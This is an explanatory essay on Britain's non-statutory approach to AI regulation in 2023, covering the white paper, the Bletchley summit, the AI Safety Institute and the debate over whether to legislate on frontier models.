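# Britain's non-statutory AI regulation and its claim to lead on AI safety

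## Britain's two AI policies of 2023

In 2023 the British government adopted two policies on artificial intelligence (AI). Under the first, which covered AI in general, it would introduce no new law for the time being, and existing regulators would apply a set of principles in their own fields. The second covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those that then powered ChatGPT. The government set up a public body to test these models and hosted an international summit on their dangers. It relied on the models' developers to give access voluntarily.

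Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, in office from October 2022 to July 2024, introduced both policies, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran them. Both were non-statutory, meaning they relied on guidance, agreement or persuasion rather than an Act of Parliament. Ministers presented the first as a way to keep burdens on business low and the second with warnings of catastrophe, and people have argued since about whether the two are consistent.

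### Laws, guidance and promises

A statute, or Act of Parliament, can oblige a company to do something, give a regulator the power to check, and set a penalty for refusal. Regulator guidance is weaker. Regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees financial firms, use it to explain how they interpret the statutes they already enforce and what they expect. A firm that ignores the guidance may well break one of those statutes, but the guidance creates no new offence. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may damage its reputation, but it faces no legal penalty.

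In 2023, Britain relied on developers' voluntary commitments to let the government examine new AI models before public release. A developer that had made this commitment could still refuse to hand over its model. A statute could have forced the developer to hand it over, while guidance could have told the developer what a regulator would like to see.

A white paper is a government document that sets out policy proposals. The UK Parliament's glossary entry, *White Papers*, defines it more narrowly, as proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill. The AI white paper of 2023 doesn't fit that definition well, because ministers used it to explain why they would not legislate yet. A government announces its main bills in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of a session of Parliament.

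A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or members of the House of Lords that examines policy and makes recommendations. The House of Commons has one for each government department, with up to 11 members who choose their own inquiries and take evidence. The government has committed to replying to each report within 60 days, although the Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer. The government does not have to accept the recommendations.

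### From white paper to taskforce

The government set out its general policy on 29 March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that ministers did not intend to legislate at first, because doing so too early could place undue burdens on businesses. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to the uses of AI in their sectors.

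Ministers left room for a law later. They anticipated a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, after an initial period and when Parliament had time, but said they would drop the idea if the principles worked well enough without it. Even with this duty, nothing in the plan would have obliged a developer to do anything before releasing a model. Ministers were aware of this gap. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the white paper discusses foundation models, the large general-purpose systems of which ChatGPT is an example. The government judged it "premature" to regulate them specifically.

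Less than a month later, on 24 April, Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce that would report directly to them. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic. Safety was only part of its job at this stage. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described a body that would build "sovereign" national capability, spread the use of the technology, and invest in infrastructure and public service procurement. The government also wanted Britain to become a "global standard bearer for AI safety".

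The government's emphasis shifted toward AI safety during May and June. Sunak met the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, in May. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. On 30 May the three executives and many researchers signed a one-sentence public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn.

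The reasons for choosing Britain were partly commercial. In the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials cited an AI sector that contributed £3.7 billion a year to the economy, employed 50,000 people and ranked third in the world behind the United States and China. They also argued that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster, and pointed to the white paper and the taskforce as evidence that it had. Sunak said that month that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", although he had just decided against new regulation at home.

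On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In March he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. His brief emphasised safety much more than the April announcement had. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research before the summit as a key focus and recorded a promise from AI companies to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. On 7 September ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

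Later that month the government told Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that it would delay its response to the white paper consultation, which had drawn more than 400 replies, until it could take account of the summit. So by the autumn the government's frontier AI policy was affecting the timetable of its general AI policy.

### The speech and the summit

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak told an audience at the Royal Society that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). In the "most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told the public not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. Britain would not "rush to regulate", he said, but would build the capacity to test models inside government. To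 do this, he announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. About 150 people attended. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides Britain's, 7 multilateral organisations, 46 universities and civil society groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Of those 40, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The civil society groups ranged from the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in present-day systems, to the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter calling for a pause. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Ritchie and colleagues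 work, also attended. Kamala Harris, then US Vice-President, and Elon Musk were among the best-known guests, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China to the summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and was not sure that Beijing would accept the invitation. China sent a delegation, which endorsed the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration.

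*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented. New Zealand, which had been listed as a confirmed attendee, joined in October 2024. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by design or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to deal with them. They affirmed that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They also encouraged all relevant actors to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

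The declaration is not legally binding. Its operative verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve". The signatories accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances, and they promised to act together on frontier risks only "as appropriate". The text contains no deadline for legislation, no level of capability at which a government must step in, and no penalty. Companies were not parties to it, so a developer that released a dangerous model would not have breached it. It is hard to think of anything a signatory government could do, short of refusing to cooperate, that would clearly breach it.

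The signatories also agreed that countries should consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach", wording close to the title and vocabulary of the March white paper. The text that Britain had gathered other countries to endorse therefore reflected its reluctance to regulate at home.

A declaration of this sort can still matter. Ritchie and colleagues say it was the first time all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk, and some of them might well have refused to sign a text with firm obligations. At the summit, countries also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to a voluntary plan for testing new models before release.

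The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that "multiple participants" thought voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". It also records a suggestion that developers should, in certain circumstances, have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The participants left these ideas to later summits in South Korea and France.

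### The AI Safety Institute

The government launched AISI on the summit's second day by making the taskforce a permanent body. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became AISI's first staff. Two other parts of the taskforce's work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, went to the department. The £100 million was therefore originally meant for those purposes as well as safety, though Sunak had described it a week before the launch as more funding for AI safety than any other country's.

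In its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave AISI the job of evaluating advanced models, doing safety research and sharing information. They promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided that it could show it still needed the money. They were also explicit about what it was not:

- It was "not a regulator" and would not decide government regulation.
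- It would not certify any system as safe, and its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests.
- It would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

In the founding paper, the government acknowledged that AISI's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Developers had promised such access to the taskforce, and the government would "seek" the same for AISI, but it had no power to demand it. Ministers presented AISI and the March white paper as parts of one plan, writing that a better understanding of the models would inform the regulatory framework and that AISI would complement the white paper's approach.

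### Two claims to lead

The government claimed throughout the year that Britain led the world on AI, but it gave different grounds at different times. In paragraph 18 of the white paper, it credited Britain's "reputation for pragmatic regulation" with making the country a leader in the international conversation about AI rules. Holding back from new law did not weaken this claim about how Britain regulates, because the government thought other countries admired its restraint.

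By October the government based its claim to lead on different grounds. Sunak said that Britain was building "world-leading capability" to evaluate models within government, that it was spending more on AI safety than anyone else, and that companies had given it "privileged access to their models", which no other country had. He concluded that Britain was doing far more than other countries to keep people safe. On the day AISI launched, the government spoke in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* of cementing Britain's position as "a world leader in AI safety". A week later it told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the summit had "firmly established" the country as a global leader in the field.

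The change was less abrupt than a comparison of March with October suggests, since the April announcement already used the language of AI safety. But the later claim is harder to sustain. A government can earn a reputation for sensible rules mostly through its own actions, but to lead in testing it also needs developers to give it models to test. Sunak was also promising to protect the public, yet AISI could only report a dangerous test result, not stop the model's release.

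Ministers seem to have felt some need for domestic rules to match. In the same update to the UK Parliament, they promised that international agreements would be "underpinned by a robust domestic regulatory framework" and that they would respond to the white paper consultation by the end of the year. They published the response in February 2024. By then the opposition had attacked the mismatch. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on the companies that develop powerful AI. Ritchie and colleagues quote his complaint that Sunak had told the public of national security risks and then said he would "not rush to take action".

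A government can reasonably test AI before it legislates, particularly when it admits that it does not yet understand the technology. But it may lose standing at home and abroad if it warns of catastrophe without imposing binding rules. Which of these better describes Britain depends largely on whether, after Bletchley, developers gave AISI access to their models and ministers moved towards law as they learned more.

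## How the white paper asked existing regulators to govern AI

In 2023 Britain had no single law on AI. A company that used AI had to obey the laws that already covered its business, such as data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 or financial services law, and might answer to a different regulator under each. In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government called this a "complex patchwork". Businesses had complained that they could not tell which rules applied to them, and ministers accepted that some risks arose in the gaps between regulators. Ministers offered regulators the five principles and some support from central government, but did not plan to extend any regulator's remit.

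### What counted as AI

The UK government defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. An adaptive system learns patterns from data and can draw inferences its programmers did not foresee, which makes its results hard to explain. An autonomous system can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for them. One of the white paper's examples, automated healthcare triage, has both traits. It predicts what is wrong with a patient from patterns in medical data and may recommend treatment directly to the patient. If the recommendation is wrong, it may be unclear who is liable.

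A law that imposed duties on AI companies would probably need a more precise definition than this, because each company would have to know whether the duties applied to it. Ministers argued that they did not need "rigid legal definitions", which would soon go out of date, because they were not writing rules for particular technologies. Regulators could define AI for their own sectors. Large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, met the white paper's definition, but this put no obligations on the companies that built them.

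Ministers also chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They said a chatbot that handles customer requests for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. They didn't want to label whole sectors high-risk either, since an AI tool in critical infrastructure might only spot superficial scratches on machinery. Regulators would weigh the risks of each use against the opportunities missed by not using AI. This approach makes sense for most products, because the harm depends on what people do with them. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer releases it before anyone knows all the uses that other companies will find for it.

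### Five principles without legal force

The UK government based its five principles on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. In outline they were:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and organisations should keep assessing the risks for as long as a system is in use.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
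- **Fairness.** AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

Ministers argued that issuing the principles without legal force would spare businesses new burdens and let the government respond faster to new technology. Regulators would apply the principles mainly by writing guidance, and each would decide how much a given principle mattered in its field. They would also have to settle conflicts between principles. For instance, checking whether an algorithm treats people fairly can be difficult without sensitive personal data about them, which other principles and laws may discourage an organisation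 from collecting.

Regulators had to apply the principles using the powers they already held. Under the safety principle, the white paper suggested that they might require companies to test their systems regularly, but a regulator could do so only if existing legislation allowed it. Ministers said the non-statutory approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so someone denied a job because of a biased algorithm would have the same legal options as before. Some regulators told the government that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles, and the government's own research found that many were short of technical expertise.

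In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do, particularly for public sector digitalisation*, Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, objected to the wording of the fairness principle. He pointed out that companies already have a legal obligation not to discriminate unlawfully, which ministers had restated as something AI systems "should" not do. He worried that regulators and companies would come to treat compliance with the law as one consideration among several. He acknowledged that a non-statutory principle cannot override an Act of Parliament, and the government did expect regulators to apply the principles in accordance with existing law. His concern was about how people would use the principles in practice, which is hard to test without a record of enforcement.

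### The central functions

To coordinate the regulators' work, the UK government proposed a set of "central functions", which it would run itself at first. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that no regulator covered, and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. They would also support a regulatory "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help companies bring new products to market. Another team would monitor whether the framework was working.

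The risk team's brief included "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) and risks from AI in biology. Ministers were therefore aware in March 2023 of the risks that became the subject of the Bletchley summit, but they treated them as something for officials to monitor. They also wrote that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

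Ministers rejected a new AI regulator, saying it would add complexity and conflict with the work of existing ones. Sanchez-Graells found this odd, because the plan depended on regulators coordinating with one another, and he saw no reason why a new body could not coordinate with them too. The government did say that an independent organisation might take over the central functions in the longer term.

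### The duty that depended on monitoring

In response to regulators and businesses that wanted more than guidance, the UK government anticipated introducing a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action on one or more of them. The duty would have given regulators a clearer mandate and addressed doubts about whether they could legally consider the principles. It would not have given them any new power to inspect companies.

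Sanchez-Graells thought even this was too weak. In his view, ministers had conflated two questions: whether companies must comply with all the principles, and whether a regulator needs to step in on a particular one. A regulator may reasonably decide it doesn't need to step in, but he argued that it should still have to make sure everyone it supervises complies with every principle.

Under paragraph 12 of the white paper, ministers would drop the duty if their monitoring showed that regulators were implementing the principles effectively without it. A reasonable argument for this condition is that a law telling regulators to do what they already do would add little and use up parliamentary time. Some respondents to the consultation also wanted to see how the principles interacted with existing law before Parliament acted.

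But the paragraph set no date for the decision and no measure of success. The government would judge its own framework using metrics it had yet to choose, and it intended to measure support for innovation as well as control of risk. If the monitoring went well, the government would drop the duty, but ministers had no deadline to act if it went badly or never took place.

### The insurer and the frontier developer

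The UK government illustrated its plan with a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which is designing an algorithm to set insurance premiums. Data protection, equality and consumer protection laws could all apply to the algorithm, as could the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The company wants to comply but has delayed the launch because it cannot work out what these laws require.

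Under the framework, the insurer could expect joint guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulators might also provide template risk assessments and point to technical standards for reducing bias. Even if it followed the guidance, the insurer would still have to comply with each statute. The principles' lack of statutory force matters little in this case because each regulator has a law to enforce.

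Now suppose that a different company has trained a frontier model and plans to release it next month. Its own tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would presumably want to see those results, have someone repeat the tests, and perhaps delay the release. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government gave three examples of regulators that could act against the companies that make AI systems, as well as those that use them:

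- The ICO could enforce data protection law if the company mishandled personal data, for example in training the model.
- The Competition and Markets Authority could enforce competition and consumer law, which applies to developers as well as to the businesses that use their models.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency could require a manufacturer to take an unsafe medical device off the market under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, and serious breaches could lead to prosecution.

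The ICO might have grounds to question this developer about personal data, and the competition authority about its conduct in the market. The medicines regulator would have a role only if the company sold a medical device. The Financial Conduct Authority could supervise an insurer that built a product on the developer's model, but only after release and only on insurance. None of the powers the government described would let a regulator order a test of whether a general-purpose model could help with biological weapons, or block the release of a model that failed.

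AISI had the expertise to run the test but was not a regulator. If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's risk officials and regulators. So the developer in this example could have withheld its results, refused a test and released the model on schedule, and the government would have had no obvious legal way to stop it.

The white paper acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to be "caught" directly within any single regulator's remit. In February 2024 ministers said more directly that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities", while their systems presented some of the greatest potential risk. They added that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the people who design and train such systems.

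The same difficulty arises after release. In another of the UK government's fictional cases, an accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, and the supplier could be in limited circumstances. The foreign developer, whose training data caused the bias, is the hardest to hold responsible, partly because some British laws apply only to companies based in Britain. Ministers said this might make businesses hesitate to adopt AI, since a firm that uses a model can be liable for a fault it had no way of finding.

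### What the white paper proposed for foundation models

In section 3.3.3 of the white paper, the UK government tried to fit foundation models into its framework. Ministers noted that researchers disagreed about how these models work, what risks they pose and even what they can do. A few organisations developed the models and many more built products on them, so a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product that relied on it.

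This could have been an argument for regulating the few companies at the top of the supply chain. Ministers were wary of that, because they thought that giving too much responsibility to developers, on the grounds that others might use their models in all sorts of ways, would hamper innovation. They judged it too soon to change the rules on liability and offered these measures instead:

- The central functions would monitor the risks and opportunities of foundation models, with large language models as a core focus.
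- Companies could use "assurance techniques", such as audits and impact assessments, along with technical standards, to show that their systems were trustworthy.
- Regulators could issue guidance or requirements to developers within their existing remits, for example on telling users what data had trained a model.

The white paper also suggested that the government could go further and monitor the computing power companies used to train their models, which is easier to measure than data or talent. This "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Ministers would have learned from such reports that a powerful model existed, but the requirement would not have let them test it. The white paper gave the requirement only as an example, and its consultation asked the public about measuring computing power. It also warned that monitoring would become less useful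 if more developers released their models openly.

### What ministers had done by July 2024

In the UK government's summary of the consultation, over half of respondents thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them well, though most said existing routes to redress were inadequate. Most agreed that a duty to have due regard to the principles would strengthen regulators' mandates. Around a third wanted further statutory measures, and many suggested giving regulators wider powers. Others feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation.

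In the February 2024 response, ministers said they had written to 13 regulators, including the Bank of England, the communications regulator Ofcom, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and had also approached the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department. They asked each body to publish its strategic approach to AI by 30 April. They also asked each to describe the risks in its sector, the steps it was taking in line with the white paper, the skills it had and those it still needed, and its activities for the next 12 months. Ministers left the form and substance of the plans to the regulators.

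The government announced £10 million to help regulators build tools and expertise. An equal split among the 14 regulators would have given each about £700,000, but the government planned to look for the most promising projects instead. On the same day, it announced £80 million for new AI research hubs.

By then the department had begun to set up some of the central functions. It had recruited a team to monitor risks across the economy and published initial guidance for regulators on the principles. It planned a steering committee for the spring, a consultation on the risk register, and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. Its AI staff, including those at AISI, had grown from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year.

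A few regulators had begun their own work on AI. The ICO had updated its guidance on AI and data protection to cover fairness, and the Competition and Markets Authority had reviewed the market for foundation models. Ministers cited both as evidence that the approach was working. That seems partly fair, but both regulators were applying laws they already enforced and might well have done the same without the white paper.

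The duty made less progress. The UK government welcomed the support for it and said it still anticipated introducing one, but said the non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" for now. It would keep the matter under review and base its decision partly on the regulators' plans and the review of their powers. Almost a year after the white paper, officials were still developing a plan for the monitoring that paragraph 12 relied on, and they intended to consult on their proposed metrics in the spring. Ministers therefore had no systematic evidence on whether regulators were applying the principles effectively without a duty. The regulators' plans were due about two months before July 2024, when Sunak's government left office without having introduced the duty.

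### The gaps between regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published the most detailed early criticism, *Regulating AI in the UK*, in July 2023. The institute supported much of what the government was doing, including its spending on AI safety, and had itself recommended central functions in an earlier report. But it found "significant gaps" in the legal and regulatory network that was supposed to apply the principles, and argued that many areas had no regulator to apply them to companies.

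Global Relay's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation* lists the areas the institute had in mind: recruitment and employment, education, policing, benefits administration, tax fraud detection and retail. In several of these, an AI system can seriously harm someone who never chose to deal with it.

Ministers and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed partly about what counts as a gap in regulation. A company that sells recruitment software must obey equality and data protection law, and ministers expected the two regulators responsible for those laws to write joint guidance with the inspectorate that oversees employment agencies. Ministers therefore saw recruitment as already having three regulators. The Institute wanted someone to be responsible for putting all five principles into effect in each field. It warned that regulators' powers varied so much that many could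 not force companies to comply with all of the principles. It also drew on an analysis by the law firm AWO, which found that existing safeguards did not properly protect people from harmful AI-assisted decisions, and that seeking redress was often too costly to be realistic.

The institute wanted the government to create the statutory duty and explain how the principles would apply where no regulator existed. It also called for mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models and asked ministers to explore giving regulators new powers to intervene with developers before harm occurred. It linked these proposals to Britain's ambitions abroad, arguing that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer without strong domestic rules to support them.

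Sanchez-Graells concentrated on the public sector, where services often have no regulator, or one with a narrow mandate. Principles that work through regulators would therefore do little to protect citizens from the state's own use of AI. Ministers had set no minimum requirements for using AI to decide who receives a public service, and had not prohibited any uses. They were also vague about who would look for gaps. In one place they told regulators to work with the government on this, and in another they gave the job to the central risk team. He suspected that the government was unwilling to constrain itself, and concluded that it hoped to regulate AI in a world-leading manner "without doing anything much at all".

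That last remark is a little unfair, given the staff and money that followed, but his point about the public sector is stronger. The UK government answered parts of the criticism in February 2024. It said it would require central government departments to publish information about how and why they used algorithms to make decisions, and would extend this to the wider public sector over time. It promised guidance on AI in recruitment by the spring and pointed to AI principles that police chiefs had endorsed. By reviewing regulators' powers, it in effect accepted that gaps might exist. Most of this was either guidance or a rule that the government had set for itself. Someone whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged for benefit fraud might be able to read how the department used it, but would still have to rely on existing law to overturn the decision.

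Ministers were also trying to change some of that law. Their Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, would have let organisations make significant decisions about people entirely by machine in more circumstances. The government argued that the existing rules were confusing and said people could still contest a decision or ask for a human to intervene. The Ada Lovelace Institute urged ministers to rethink parts of the bill, including its changes to the rules that hold organisations accountable for their use of data.

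## The government's reasons for not legislating on frontier AI

Sunak gave his reasons for holding back from law in a short passage of his speech of 26 October 2023. Ministers had given others in the March white paper, and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, added more in Parliament that November. Nobody in government set out the whole argument in one place, but it runs roughly as follows:

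1. Early law would burden business and stifle innovation.
2. Nobody can write sensible law for a technology they do not yet understand.
3. The state must therefore build the capacity to test models before it regulates them.
4. In the meantime, non-statutory principles can adapt to new technology faster than a statute can.
5. Most leading developers are foreign, so a British law would have limited reach, and they may cooperate more freely if nobody compels them.

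On this reasoning, Britain should test first and legislate later if necessary. The point about foreign developers is partly inferred, because Sunak did not make it in the speech and Camrose only came close to it in his evidence to Parliament.

### The burden on business

Sunak called his reluctance to regulate "a point of principle" and said the government would always have a presumption in favour of innovation. The government's white paper had cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, which warned that rushing to regulate AI risked stifling it. Ministers were particularly worried about small companies. Most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people, and many cannot afford both to comply with complicated rules and to develop new products.

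The white paper also contains evidence in favour of legislating. Companies that complained about the patchwork of existing law told ministers that uncertainty could hold back innovation, and ministers wrote that product safety legislation had led companies to invent safer products. So the cost to business depends a good deal on which law Parliament passes. A statute on frontier models would have applied to a few developers, some of them among the richest companies in the world. The small firms that ministers were worried about would mostly have been customers of those developers. They might have paid more or waited longer for a new model, but they would have had some assurance that someone had tested it.

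Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, questioned whether delay would spare companies much. He argued on 14 November that British companies would follow American and European rules anyway in order to sell there, leaving Britain with "external regulation and none of our own" (Hansard, 2023). Matthias Holweg, a professor at Oxford's business school, had made a similar point when responding to Sunak's speech in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023). He thought companies would comply with one global standard, probably the European Union's AI Act, and that most would find Britain's decision irrelevant. If he was right, a British law along European lines would have added little to companies' compliance costs, though it might not have achieved much either.

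Business groups mostly welcomed the delay. The CBI (2023), an employers' organisation, was pleased that Britain would not "rush to regulate", but asked the government to implement the white paper with as much vigour as it was giving the summit. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open-source technology group OpenUK, said Sunak had "got it right" and might avoid Europe's mistakes. By February 2024 the government could name Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of its approach. These companies would have been among the first to face any new duties, so their support is weak evidence that the approach protected the public.

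ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* argued the opposite, that companies wanted clarity and oversight. Its evidence was weak, because the surveys it cited showed that managers were worried about AI, but not that they wanted a British statute. In one, 99% of European business and IT professionals were worried about criminals and other attackers exploiting AI. In another, 59% of senior European executives were seriously concerned about the risks of adopting it. The UK government had better evidence. Its white paper reported that industry strongly supported starting with non-statutory measures, but that some businesses wanted the government to go further. In the later consultation, some respondents said that the unclear timetable was causing uncertainty. Many firms seem to have wanted rules that were light and predictable, but ministers had not made theirs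 predictable.

### Law for a technology nobody fully understands

Sunak asked how the government could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He told journalists after the speech that he wanted to "first build the understanding" and move to something more practical later, "when we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak: UK shouldn’t ‘rush to regulate’ AI despite dossier of dangers*. Camrose told the Lords that regulating AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925, an analogy he took from the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

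On the day of the speech, Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called Sunak's view "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford collection, because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. He also disputed that law has to wait for the technology. The European Union regulated automated data processing in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, long before modern AI, and discrimination laws apply whatever technology a company uses. In both cases, legislators decided which values to protect and expected companies to comply. If governments wait to see what AI does, Mittelstadt argued, the private sector ends up deciding what it is appropriate to regulate. He added that companies may have built frontier models by violating copyright, privacy and data protection law on an unprecedented scale.

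Mittelstadt's reply is strongest on harms that researchers had already documented, such as bias and the misuse of personal data. It is weaker on the dangers Sunak stressed. In 2023 nobody could predict with much confidence whether the next model would help someone build a biological weapon, and even its developer would have had to test it first.

But this lack of understanding is a better argument against some laws than others. To set a safe limit on what models can do, Parliament would have needed knowledge that nobody had. It would have needed to know much less to require developers to report large models, hand over their test results or give government testers access. A statutory reporting requirement like the one ministers had suggested in the white paper would have helped the government gain the understanding that Sunak said it lacked.

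Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, shared Sunak's caution about evidence and doubted that people could learn much about long-term risks without data. He wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of self-driving cars in San Francisco, and said regulation might be needed if the companies refused to share their data. In the Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked for a similar requirement, that developers publish their training data. According to Hansard, Camrose answered that leading companies had published their safety policies at the government's request, which he called "a race to the top". He said putting such practices into regulation was "something we continue to look at".

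Sunak and Camrose also set a very high standard for how much the government had to know before legislating. Camrose told the Lords that he opposed only legislation that came before "fully understanding" the technology, its benefits and its risks. Developers kept releasing more capable models, so officials who fully understood one generation would soon have had to study the next. By February 2024 the government had softened the standard and spoke of legislating "once understanding of risk has matured". This is more achievable, although it is hard to say how anyone would know when that point had been reached.

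### Testing before regulating

The government did lack expertise, and its need to gain more is the best-supported part of its argument. In February 2024 it admitted that developers were building systems that "outpace the ability of government and regulators to make them safe", and it described its first challenge as "one of knowledge". A regulator would have struggled to enforce a rule on dangerous biological knowledge in models without staff who could test for it. Ministers also put money into building expertise. In the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a Lords hearing on 28 November, Camrose estimated AISI's budget at about £65 million a year.

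The government could have started work on a bill while testing began under voluntary agreements. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the department's deputy director for AI regulation, told the same hearing that these agreements let AISI "crack on with things right now" instead of waiting for legislation, which can take a while. She was right that agreements are faster, but if legislation takes years, ministers also had a reason to start on it early.

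A more serious difficulty was that the government's plan to obtain the models depended on the developers' consent. Sunak complained that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it. They had incentives to build the best models quickest, he said, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Only nation states had "the power and legitimacy" to keep people safe. Yet later in the same speech he praised the privileged access that these companies had chosen to grant.

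Under this arrangement AISI would do the testing, but each company would decide whether to grant it access. A developer that expected a bad result would have the most reason to refuse or delay, and that is when the public would most need an outside test. Sunak did not trust the companies to test themselves because they were competing, and competition could also affect whether they grant access. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in the University of Oxford collection that no industry can regulate itself and recommended that politicians read *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book on how governments came to regulate cars.

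Ministers disagreed about how much competition mattered. At the Lords hearing, the Bishop of Leeds suggested that voluntary commitments might control the technology but not the commercial drive behind it. Camrose did not think this was "the principal driver" and said companies were working with the government in a spirit of openness. Less than three months later, the UK government wrote of "intense competition between companies to release ever-more-capable systems" and accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

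Voluntary access still had some value, because AISI could learn from the models that companies did provide, and in 2023 no British official had a legal right to see any of them. The bishop asked Camrose at the Communications and Digital Select Committee what would happen if a business declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that if the business was not breaking an existing rule, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate", and the government should then move quickly. Cooperation was therefore voluntary, but refusal could lead to legislation. That possibility would put pressure on a reluctant developer only if it believed that the government could legislate quickly, and in November 2023 ministers had announced no bill.

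### Principles, statutes and speed

Ministers argued in the white paper that rigid legal requirements would make it harder to respond to new technology. The Online Safety Bill was begun when David Cameron was prime minister and became law in the week of Sunak's speech. According to PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*, Camrose said the bill could not be the model for AI, because the technology would have "moved on" by the time Parliament finished. He concluded that the government had to draw up AI safety regulation faster, not that it should wait.

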